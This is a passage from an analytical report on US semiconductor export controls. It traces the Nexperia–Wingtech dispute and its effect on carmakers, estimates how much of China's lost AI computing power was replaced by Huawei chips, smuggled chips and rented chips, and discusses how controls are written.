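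Customs offices also record where a shipment starts, not who owns the seller. Applied Materials and KLA, two of the largest American toolmakers, build machines in Singapore, and a third, Lam Research, builds them in Malaysia. When one of these plants ships to China, the sale counts as Singaporean or Malaysian. Some of Singapore's 94 percent rise may therefore come from American companies supplying the same Chinese customers from another factory.

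## Nexperia and the carmakers, a case of spillover from one listed parent

The Entity List entry for Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, affected particular car factories through its Dutch subsidiary, Nexperia. Court rulings, ministers' letters and company accounts make it possible to trace how the effects spread.

Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other simple components that switch currents or protect circuits. The business grew out of Philips and later belonged to the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which sold it to Chinese investors in 2017. Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the company ships more than 110 billion products a year.

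Most of Nexperia's wafers come from factories in Germany and Britain. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, which they package and test, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). About 70 percent of shipments used to leave from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

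### From the listing to the shortage

Most of the dates for September and October 2025 come from *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025), a later letter from the Dutch economics minister of the time.

- **December 2024.** BIS listed Wingtech, citing a risk of diversion to the Chinese military, as Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) recounts. The listing did not automatically cover Nexperia.
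- **June 2025.** American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, stayed. DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes the minutes: "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced."
- **September 18–25, 2025.** The ministry received reports that Zhang was moving money, technology and patents to a company of his own outside the group, and that he planned to close or shrink the European sites. On September 25 the minister decided in principle to intervene.
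- **September 29–30.** BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia after a 60-day grace period. A day later the minister used a 1952 emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to stop Nexperia from moving assets or dismissing executives without permission.
- **October 1–7.** Several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator.
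- **October 4.** China barred Nexperia's Chinese units and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished components.
- **October 26.** Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, on the grounds that local managers had not paid for them.
- **November 2025.** After a deal between the United States and China, Beijing began to exempt some buyers from the export ban. The German parts maker Aumovio was the first to announce an exemption, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. On November 19 the minister suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in force.

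### Cheap chips and stopped factories

The main path through the network runs as follows.

Wingtech → Nexperia → parts makers such as Aumovio → carmakers such as Honda

Wingtech owns Nexperia, so each firm's degree depends on whether Nexperia counts as part of the target.

| Firm | Links from the target, Nexperia included in it | Links from the target, Nexperia separate |
|---|---|---|
| Wingtech | 0 | 0 |
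| Nexperia | 0 | 1 |
| Parts makers | 1 | 2 |
| Carmakers | 2 | 3 |

The first column fits the case better because the Affiliates Rule would have covered Nexperia too. In that column, the parts makers are first-degree partners and the carmakers are second-degree partners, except for any carmaker that buys directly from Nexperia.

Honda has published the most about its losses. It adjusted output at its other North American plants from October 27 and halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28, according to CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025). About 110,000 vehicles were affected, according to a memo to dealers. Honda also planned to close its Suzuka and Yorii plants in Japan on January 5 and 6 of the following year and run them at reduced capacity for three more days, SemiMedia reports.

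In November Honda cut its forecast of worldwide car sales for the year from 3.62 million to 3.34 million, according to Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025). Only part of the cut was due to chips, since Honda also lowered its target for Asia by 165,000 cars because of weak sales there, according to World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. The 110,000 North American vehicles make up most of the rest and about two-fifths of the whole cut. They equal 3 percent of the earlier forecast, close to the 2.8 points of growth that customers' customers lost after the Japanese earthquake.

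Honda put the cost of the chip shortage at 150 billion yen, about $1 billion, or roughly $9,000 for each of those 110,000 vehicles. Nexperia's products sold for an average of under two cents in 2024, based on revenue of $2.06 billion and 110 billion products. That is less than the six-cent power chip that Elliott and Jackson use to illustrate an essential input. Techzine reports that Volkswagen uses around 2,000 Nexperia chips per vehicle. If Honda uses as many, each car contains about $40 worth of them, and each car Honda could not build cost it more than 200 times that amount. At that ratio the chips behaved like an essential input, at least for a few weeks.

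Nexperia's chips also had little to do with the purpose of the control. Associated Press' *Dutch government intervenes in Chinese-owned Nexperia over 'serious governance shortcomings'* (2025) reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the December 2024 listings as a way to impair China's use of advanced technologies that threaten American security. Nexperia's products use old manufacturing processes and do little computing.

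Other carmakers fared better than Honda. At the end of October Volkswagen had enough Nexperia chips for little more than a week, but it found alternative suppliers and kept its lines running. The European carmakers' association warned in early November that some of its members had only a few days of stock left, and the Dutch ministry confirmed that production had stopped at some companies, without naming them. Honda's losses are therefore probably near the upper end, and applying its figures to the whole industry would exaggerate the total.

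No comparable figures exist for the parts makers, so the second-degree share of the damage is unknown. The orders that Honda's other suppliers lost while its Celaya plant was idle were also never measured.

### Which decision stopped the chips

Three governments and a court acted within a week, and each party blames another.

China's export ban is the most direct cause of the shortage in October and early November, because it blocked the finished chips at the point where most of them left the factory. The ministry said the Dutch order let normal production and exports continue, and Nexperia expected its daily operations to carry on.

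The headquarters' decision to stop sending wafers cannot have caused the first stoppages. Honda halted production at Celaya two days after it, too soon for a lack of wafers to cause a shortage of car parts, and Nexperia China claimed on November 3 to have enough wafers for the rest of the year. But the decision probably helped prolong the shortage beyond the ban. On November 28, well after Beijing had begun to grant exemptions, Nexperia still warned customers in several industries that production halts were imminent.

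Mistrust between the two halves of the company also made the available chips less useful. Headquarters told customers in November that it could not guarantee the authenticity or quality of chips made in China after October 13. A carmaker that needs every component certified might hesitate to use such a chip even with an export licence.

The Dutch measures set off the Chinese ban, so the government and the court share responsibility for the outcome even though neither blocked a shipment. How to divide it is less certain, because the minister's order and the court's suspension of Zhang both came before the ban. The split persisted after the minister suspended his order, which suggests that the court's measures mattered more in the later months. China's commerce ministry takes that view in *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), an article in the Chinese state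 newspaper Global Times. It calls the court ruling a key obstacle to a settlement and holds the Dutch side responsible for the disruption. Nexperia (2026) blames the managers of its Chinese units, accusing them of refusing wafer deliveries, withholding payments and opening unauthorised bank accounts.

The American rule had almost no direct effect. It would have restricted what Nexperia could buy from American suppliers, not what it could sell to carmakers. After the deal with China, and before the grace period ended on November 28, Nexperia reported that it would be exempt for a year. The rule's publication did not prompt the Dutch order either, since the minister had decided in principle four days earlier.

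American export controls may have had a large indirect effect on Nexperia. The Dutch government had been discussing changes to the company's management, partly to keep it out of reach of American restrictions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found preliminarily that Nexperia had promised the state such changes because of the 50 percent rule and then failed to make them. When the court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", according to its own summary (Rechtspraak, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). Sources quoted in the Dutch newspaper NRC also linked his plans to the 2024 listing. If they are right, the controls gave a Chinese owner a reason to move technology to China, which they were meant to prevent.

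Zhang may also have acted out of personal interest. Court documents describe pressure on Nexperia to order $200 million of wafers from WingSkySemi, a Chinese company he had founded, when Nexperia needed only $70 million to $80 million. That conflict of interest could have led to a court case even without any American rule. The investigation is meant to establish whether there was mismanagement. Zhang's lawyers have described him as an entrepreneur coping with geopolitical difficulties, and Wingtech's lawyers say the Dutch intervention "blindsided" the company, as The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* reports. The minister denied acting under American pressure.

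The American listing and the threat of a wider rule therefore look like a contributing cause, but the shortage also depended on several further decisions that a different minister, judge or government might not have made. The network models leave out such decisions. The largest break in supply came from a government's retaliation, and it hit firms that the United States had no wish to harm. This case shows that such spillover can happen, but not how often a listed parent's foreign subsidiary will set off a dispute like this one. There is also no similar, unlisted company to show what would have happened to Nexperia without the American measures.

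### Two supply chains where there was one

The split left Nexperia's Chinese half with packaging plants but no European wafers, and its Dutch half with wafers but without most of its packaging capacity.

Nexperia China told customers in December 2025 that it had secured enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026. In March it announced small batches of components made on 12-inch wafers, which yield more than twice as many chips as 8-inch wafers. At a product launch in August, its chief executive said the company had gone from the wafer cut-off to mass production on 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, according to China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026).

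That claim goes somewhat further than the company's other statements. A month later its head told Yicai Global that the new wafers had reached "risk production", the trial stage before full-volume production, in July and August. He expected the three main product lines to have an entirely domestic supply chain by the end of the year.

Nexperia China also said it had delivered over 40 billion chips in those 11 months. If Dongguan used to ship 70 percent of 110 billion products a year, it would normally have shipped about 71 billion in that time, so Nexperia China's deliveries were a little under three-fifths of the old volume. Some of the 40 billion must have come from European wafers already in stock, so domestic wafers had replaced an even smaller share.

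The Dutch half added packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, up 9.3 percent on the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). The undivided company averaged $515 million a quarter in 2024. If Dongguan, which handled 70 percent of shipments, also brought in 70 percent of revenue, the Dutch half would have kept about $155 million a quarter without new capacity. On that assumption, it has recovered $234 million of the $360 million it would have lost, an offset share of 65 percent. If Dongguan brought in only half of revenue, the share is 51 percent. Higher chip prices may account for some of the recovery.

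Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that demand still exceeds what the company can make. He also said that some customers now prefer suppliers with no Chinese supply chain, which brings Nexperia extra business, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*Nexperia CEO称与中国业务复合仍有希望*, 2026). Other customers have moved elsewhere. *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), a March briefing by the law firm CMS, concludes that car companies had found solutions. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that rival makers of power chips had probably taken some of Nexperia China's market share.

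Rebuilding was expensive. Nexperia booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of its Chinese units, compared with operating income of about $414 million before one-off items in 2025 (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). Its revenue fell by only 1 percent that year, so sales figures alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

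Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia entities for $2 billion, alleging that they built a separate supply chain in China that disrupted its operations and competes with it. Wingtech rejects the allegations. It had already sued Nexperia and three of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The Dutch company owns the group's patents worldwide and has won an injunction that stops Nexperia China from using a Chinese judgment to limit those rights in the EU. European buyers of the Chinese half's chips could therefore face patent disputes, so the delivery figures overstate how fully those chips work as replacements.

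Tilger has said the two halves could still reunite, but the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia see a serious risk in returning control to Wingtech. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they cite export controls in several countries where Nexperia does business. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and hold only a minority of the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. A minority holding would put the Dutch half below the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent threshold, so the rule, though on hold, still gives Nexperia's managers a reason to keep the company apart from its owner.

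## Advanced AI chips in China, and how much of the lost supply was replaced

Nexperia's customers lost parts that cost about two cents each, and rival makers of simple chips could replace many of them within months. Almost no company can match Nvidia's best AI processors, so a Chinese buyer that loses them has to get its computing power from a mix of weaker, smuggled and rented chips.

To add up these chips, researchers convert each into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. A B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives these estimated totals for chips that Chinese users have acquired or can use remotely.

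| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The legal and Chinese-made figures come largely from company reports. ChinaTalk estimated the other two with simulations that draw random values for the uncertain inputs many thousands of times and record the spread of results.

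A second estimate by ChinaTalk, worked backwards from the computing that Chinese AI models need, was also 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment. The plausible range is 10 to 30 percent, and each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000.

### What Nvidia and AMD could still sell

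Most of the legal chips were models that Nvidia designed to fall within the American limits. The last of them, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, Nvidia's best chip of the same generation. But its memory was very fast, which made it good at running finished models (inference), so H100-equivalents understate its value. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, for almost $18 billion, before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. ChinaTalk counts these as 224,000 H100-equivalents. AMD sold about 32,500 of its comparable chip.

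Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, reports that China legally received about a million Nvidia processors in 2024. That leaves roughly half a million H20s, or 75,000 H100-equivalents, for early 2025. Sales then nearly stopped. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter Fortune (2025) reported on that August, and sold only about $50 million worth in the next, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. By then American rules were not the only obstacle, because Beijing had restricted imports of the chip after Washington lifted its own restriction in July 2025.

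In 2026 the licensed chip was the much stronger H200. According to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an American official said in July that deliveries had begun in very small numbers. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter.

The sales mattered more to China than to Nvidia. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, with more than a third of the computing power of the chips Huawei probably makes in a quarter. The route was expensive because the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said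 that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Huawei's return to advanced chips

Huawei designs its own phone processors and its own Ascend AI chips, and TSMC used to make both. When TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020, Huawei turned to SMIC. For almost three years its new phones ran on stockpiled processors or on 4G processors that the American company Qualcomm sold it under licence. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, whose processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, a generation TSMC had introduced five years earlier.

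Huawei's output of AI chips grew quickly after that. Early reports put it at 200,000 for 2024. In a later study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million processors from Nvidia.

Many of these chips, though sold as Chinese, contained foreign parts. When analysts took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found that TSMC had made its logic dies, the silicon that does the calculating. Its high-bandwidth memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled some of these parts and obtained others illegally.

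SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it exposes the same layer several times on older lithography machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's lead to stay at about two to one until 2030.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is a further limit, and it falls steeply as dies get larger. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of dies the size of the 910C's, 665 square millimetres, would have no defect, compared with 45 percent of dies of 400 square millimetres. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of the smaller size, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason.

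SMIC still appears to have the capacity to make more Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In the firm's baseline forecast, Ascend production needs at most 20,000 wafers a month.

### Memory as the tightest limit

Huawei has a greater shortage of memory than of logic dies. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US controls of December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates this year's production from the number of chips each source of memory can support. The last column below converts its unit figures to H100-equivalents, using about 0.77 for a 910C, from ChinaTalk, and 0.5 for a 950.

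| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled Korean memory | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100-equivalents. On these figures, more than two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that it may not be able to get again. A similar share comes from a chip that Huawei designed around slower memory, which limits the tasks the chip can do well.

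The row for Chinese high-bandwidth memory is the least certain. As late as November 25, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet produced such memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its September conference Huawei moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

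### Other Chinese designers turn to domestic suppliers

ChinaTalk counts about 204,000 H100-equivalents from all the other Chinese designers combined, less than a third of Huawei's 700,000. Alibaba's chip unit accounts for 70,500 and Cambricon for 44,000. Several of the smaller firms' figures stop in mid-2025, so the true total is probably higher.

Many of these firms own no factory and rely on outside manufacturers. An American rule of November 2026, known mainly for restricting remote access, also tightened the terms on which foreign foundries and packagers may work for them. Within days, several firms said they were already using Chinese suppliers. Biren said it had replaced the affected parts and services with domestic or in-house ones. Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame said production was on schedule and they were working with several domestic partners, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese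 AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*.

Investors were less confident, and shares in Biren, Iluvatar and MetaX, another designer, fell to their lowest since the companies went public, then recovered slightly. The companies gave no volumes and had an obvious reason to reassure shareholders.

Even if every statement is accurate, a designer that moves an order from a foreign factory to a Chinese one adds to China's supply only if the Chinese factory has spare capacity. SMIC may have some, but the memory makers do not. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of the high-bandwidth memory made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, in 2026. It expects that share to fall to 65 percent by 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for the memory. Some of the other designers' gains will therefore come at Huawei's expense.

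### Diverted chips

Nobody records smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates. The first, from the export side, adds up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then discounts unproven allegations and scales up the result for undetected cases, assuming that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent. This gives a median of 530,000. The second, from the Chinese side, multiplies the number of sellers that reporters found by the volume each seems to handle, which gives a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

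| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |

The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed the center's method. Both estimates also depend heavily on a few cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the allegations that Epoch AI counts. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

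U.S. prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted servers worth $2.5 billion through another company. The indictment specifically describes only $510 million worth as reaching China.

Customs data offer a partial check on the 660,000 figure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If smuggled chips explain the whole gap, and they cost as much per unit of computing power as in the Supermicro case, they amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, just over a quarter of the 660,000. Some of the gap may be recording error, but the data don't come from prosecutors or reporters.

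Enforcement has increased, but cases can move slowly. The Department of Justice (2026) says prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia later found about 86,000 at its sites. Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The American criminal investigation continues.

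On November 23, 2026, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List because it saw a high risk that they would divert advanced computing items to unauthorised users. Three are in Malaysia (MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix), three in Singapore (Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata) and one in Thailand (Megaspeed Thailand). Supplying them with any item under American jurisdiction now requires a licence, with a presumption of denial, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒*, 2026). BIS described no specific transactions and did not say how the companies are related, although two of the Malaysian companies gave the same three addresses.

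The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it probably blocks few chips that the company would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The listing also makes it harder for the seven listed entities to buy from other sellers, and it serves as a warning to other firms in the region.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent time on advanced chips in a foreign data centre. This was legal for most of the period since 2022, and ChinaTalk estimates that it became China's largest single source of advanced computing power, at about a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk reached that figure by counting known projects and applying a multiplier to account for unreported ones. The known projects include a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

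The range of 600,000 to 1.8 million is wide because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. Supply would not have limited how much Chinese customers could rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent, so Chinese customers would be using roughly a ninth of the rentable total.

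The delay in sending data over long distances seems a weak objection to training large models on rented chips, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips inside one building. ChinaTalk cites this delay as a reason to doubt that rented chips are much use for such training. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. Renting is also less secure than owning, because a government can end access to a rented chip but can do little about one already in China.

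### The offset share for 2025

Estimating the share of lost supply that was replaced in 2025 requires a figure for what Chinese buyers would have bought without controls. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. At $40,000 per Blackwell chip, that would buy 1.25 million chips, or 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the 75,000 H100-equivalents that arrived as H20s leaves a loss of about 3 million.

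The rows below rest on rough assumptions. Huawei's 800,000 Ascend chips count at the average speed of the two models it sold. Half of the other designers' chips and half of the rented ones count as additions in 2025. Chinese chips get a quality factor of 0.8 (range 0.6 to 1) because their less mature software often leaves them further below their peak speed than Nvidia's chips. Costs are per unit of computing power, relative to a legal purchase from Nvidia.

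| Source | H100-equivalents added | After quality adjustment | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 450,000 | 360,000 | 160,000 to 610,000 | 1 to 3.4 times |
| Other Chinese designers | 100,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 to 200,000 | No estimate |
| Diverted chips | 480,000 | 480,000 | 190,000 to 1.29 million | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Rented abroad | 510,000 | 510,000 | 300,000 to 900,000 | No estimate |
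| Total | 1.54 million | 1.43 million | 680,000 to 3 million | |

The central estimate is that 47 percent of the lost supply was replaced. The estimate falls to 30 percent without rented chips, and to 14 percent with Chinese-made chips alone. It would be 22 percent if every source were at the bottom of its range and 98 percent if every source were at the top, though they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

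Huawei's cost range comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, with Nvidia's B300. The Ascend costs about 3.4 times as much as the B300 per unit of arithmetic speed but the same per unit of memory speed, so it is poor value for training but fair value for some inference.

The estimate depends as much on the assumed demand as on anything in the table. Huang had a commercial reason to describe the Chinese market as large, and if Chinese buyers would have spent only half of his figure, the central share rises to 96 percent. Some of the replacements would probably have existed without controls, which would lower the share. Huawei was already selling AI chips in 2019, and ByteDance would want data centres abroad for its foreign users anyway. Some of the 2025 shortfall was also China's choice, because Beijing set its own limits on the H20. A share between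 a third and two-thirds seems most reasonable, with roughly two-thirds of the replacement coming from American-designed chips that a government can still try to cut off.

### Chinese supply beside American supply

Huawei's computing output in 2025 was about 4 percent of Nvidia's, if Nvidia's 4.5 million processors were mostly Blackwells. Both companies are roughly doubling their output in 2026, Nvidia to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's remains just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the figure is 6 percent at most.

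The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips, or 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million from the United States, the Hudson Institute reports.

Licensing decisions could change the balance far more quickly than Huawei can. The Institute for Progress estimates that with no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. It estimates that the ratio would fall below four if the American government allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China. The think tank argues against such sales, and its result depends on how many chips it assumes Nvidia would ship, but the difference between the two estimates is wide enough to allow for large errors.

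Chinese AI companies' experience also points to a shortage. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since told investors that about four Ascends do the work of one Blackwell. His figure is plausible, since Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compared the specifications and found ratios of about 3:1 for the 910C and 4.5:1 to 5.1:1 for the 950.

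Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. The Business Times reported this in November 2026, citing unnamed sources. If the time between releases depends mainly on computing power, the estimate implies that Moonshot gets about half of its computing power abroad.

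### Whether controls slowed China or built its industry

The strongest evidence that controls slowed China is how little computing power it can make without foreign parts. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered a scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing output would still fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

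The same calculation also supports the opposite view. The Council called its assumptions very aggressive, and its 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now treats 800,000 as Huawei's actual output for that year. Chinese firms have also taken over much of the home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate AI server sales as Nvidia retreats. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to supply nine-tenths of the domestic market. Customers with no alternative also help Huawei find and fix faults in its software, long one of its main weaknesses.

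Market share is a poor measure of replacement. If Nvidia sells 90 chips in a market and Huawei sells 10, and a control removes Nvidia while Huawei's sales grow to 18, Huawei's share rises from 10 to 100 percent but buyers get 82 percent fewer chips. Growth in Huawei's sales is better evidence of replacement, but much of that growth has so far relied on TSMC dies and Korean memory. China was also subsidising its chip industry before the controls, so some of the growth would have happened without them.

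The evidence for a slowdown is therefore stronger for the years up to 2026, while the case that controls built an industry depends mostly on what Chinese factories do next. The clearest test is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI expects it to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case, China's capacity for such memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. This would be four to six times what Chinese buyers might have bought from Nvidia in 2025, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

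## What the evidence implies for how controls are written

Chinese buyers probably replaced between a third and two-thirds of the AI computing power they lost to export controls in 2025. Most of the replacement came from smuggled or legally rented American-designed chips. The wording of a control determines which of these routes stay legal, and how many firms with no connection to the target have to apply for licences, check their customers or find new suppliers.

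### Naming firms or controlling products

An Entity List entry stops a firm from buying, under its own name, most goods within American jurisdiction. Other firms in the same country can still buy them, so the listed firm can look for a subsidiary, a business it has sold or a trader to buy on its behalf. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted in 2024 that the list works by address, so a chipmaker can also move restricted technology from a listed plant to an unlisted one on the same site.

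American suppliers lost about 8 percent of their revenue after listings. Although a listing names one firm, roughly six-sevenths of the customer relationships these suppliers lost were with Chinese firms that BIS had not listed.

A front company in China can't get around a product control that covers the whole country, because it needs a licence too. Buyers can still use routes outside China, and sellers can redesign products to fall just within the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800. The control also affects every Chinese user of the item, including foreign-owned factories. But it may make sellers less wary of selling items it doesn't cover. A supplier of older chips can check that a product control excludes them, but it can't know which customer BIS will list next. No study has compared suppliers' caution after product controls and after customer listings, so this advantage is only a guess.

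BIS can also allow sales on conditions. Its January 2026 terms for chips like the H200, published in the Federal Register, require assurances that the sales will not take foundry capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer must also keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. That makes a Chinese data centre responsible for enforcing American rules against other Chinese firms, and BIS has few ways to check whether it does.

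### Covering subsidiaries

A listed firm can set up a separate company, which its listing does not cover, and buy through it until BIS lists that company too. BIS gave this as its main reason for the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register on September 30, 2025.

Under the rule, sellers need a licence to supply any firm that is at least half owned by listed entities. Stakes add up, so the rule covers a toolmaker if one listed firm owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of a holding company that owns half of a factory, the rule covers the factory, although the listed firm's share of the factory's profits is only a quarter. BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions, which many exporters already check, and asked for comments on whether the threshold should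 be lower.

The seller has to find out who owns its customer and is liable even for an honest mistake. If it can't determine the ownership, it has to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping. BIS also told sellers to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign.

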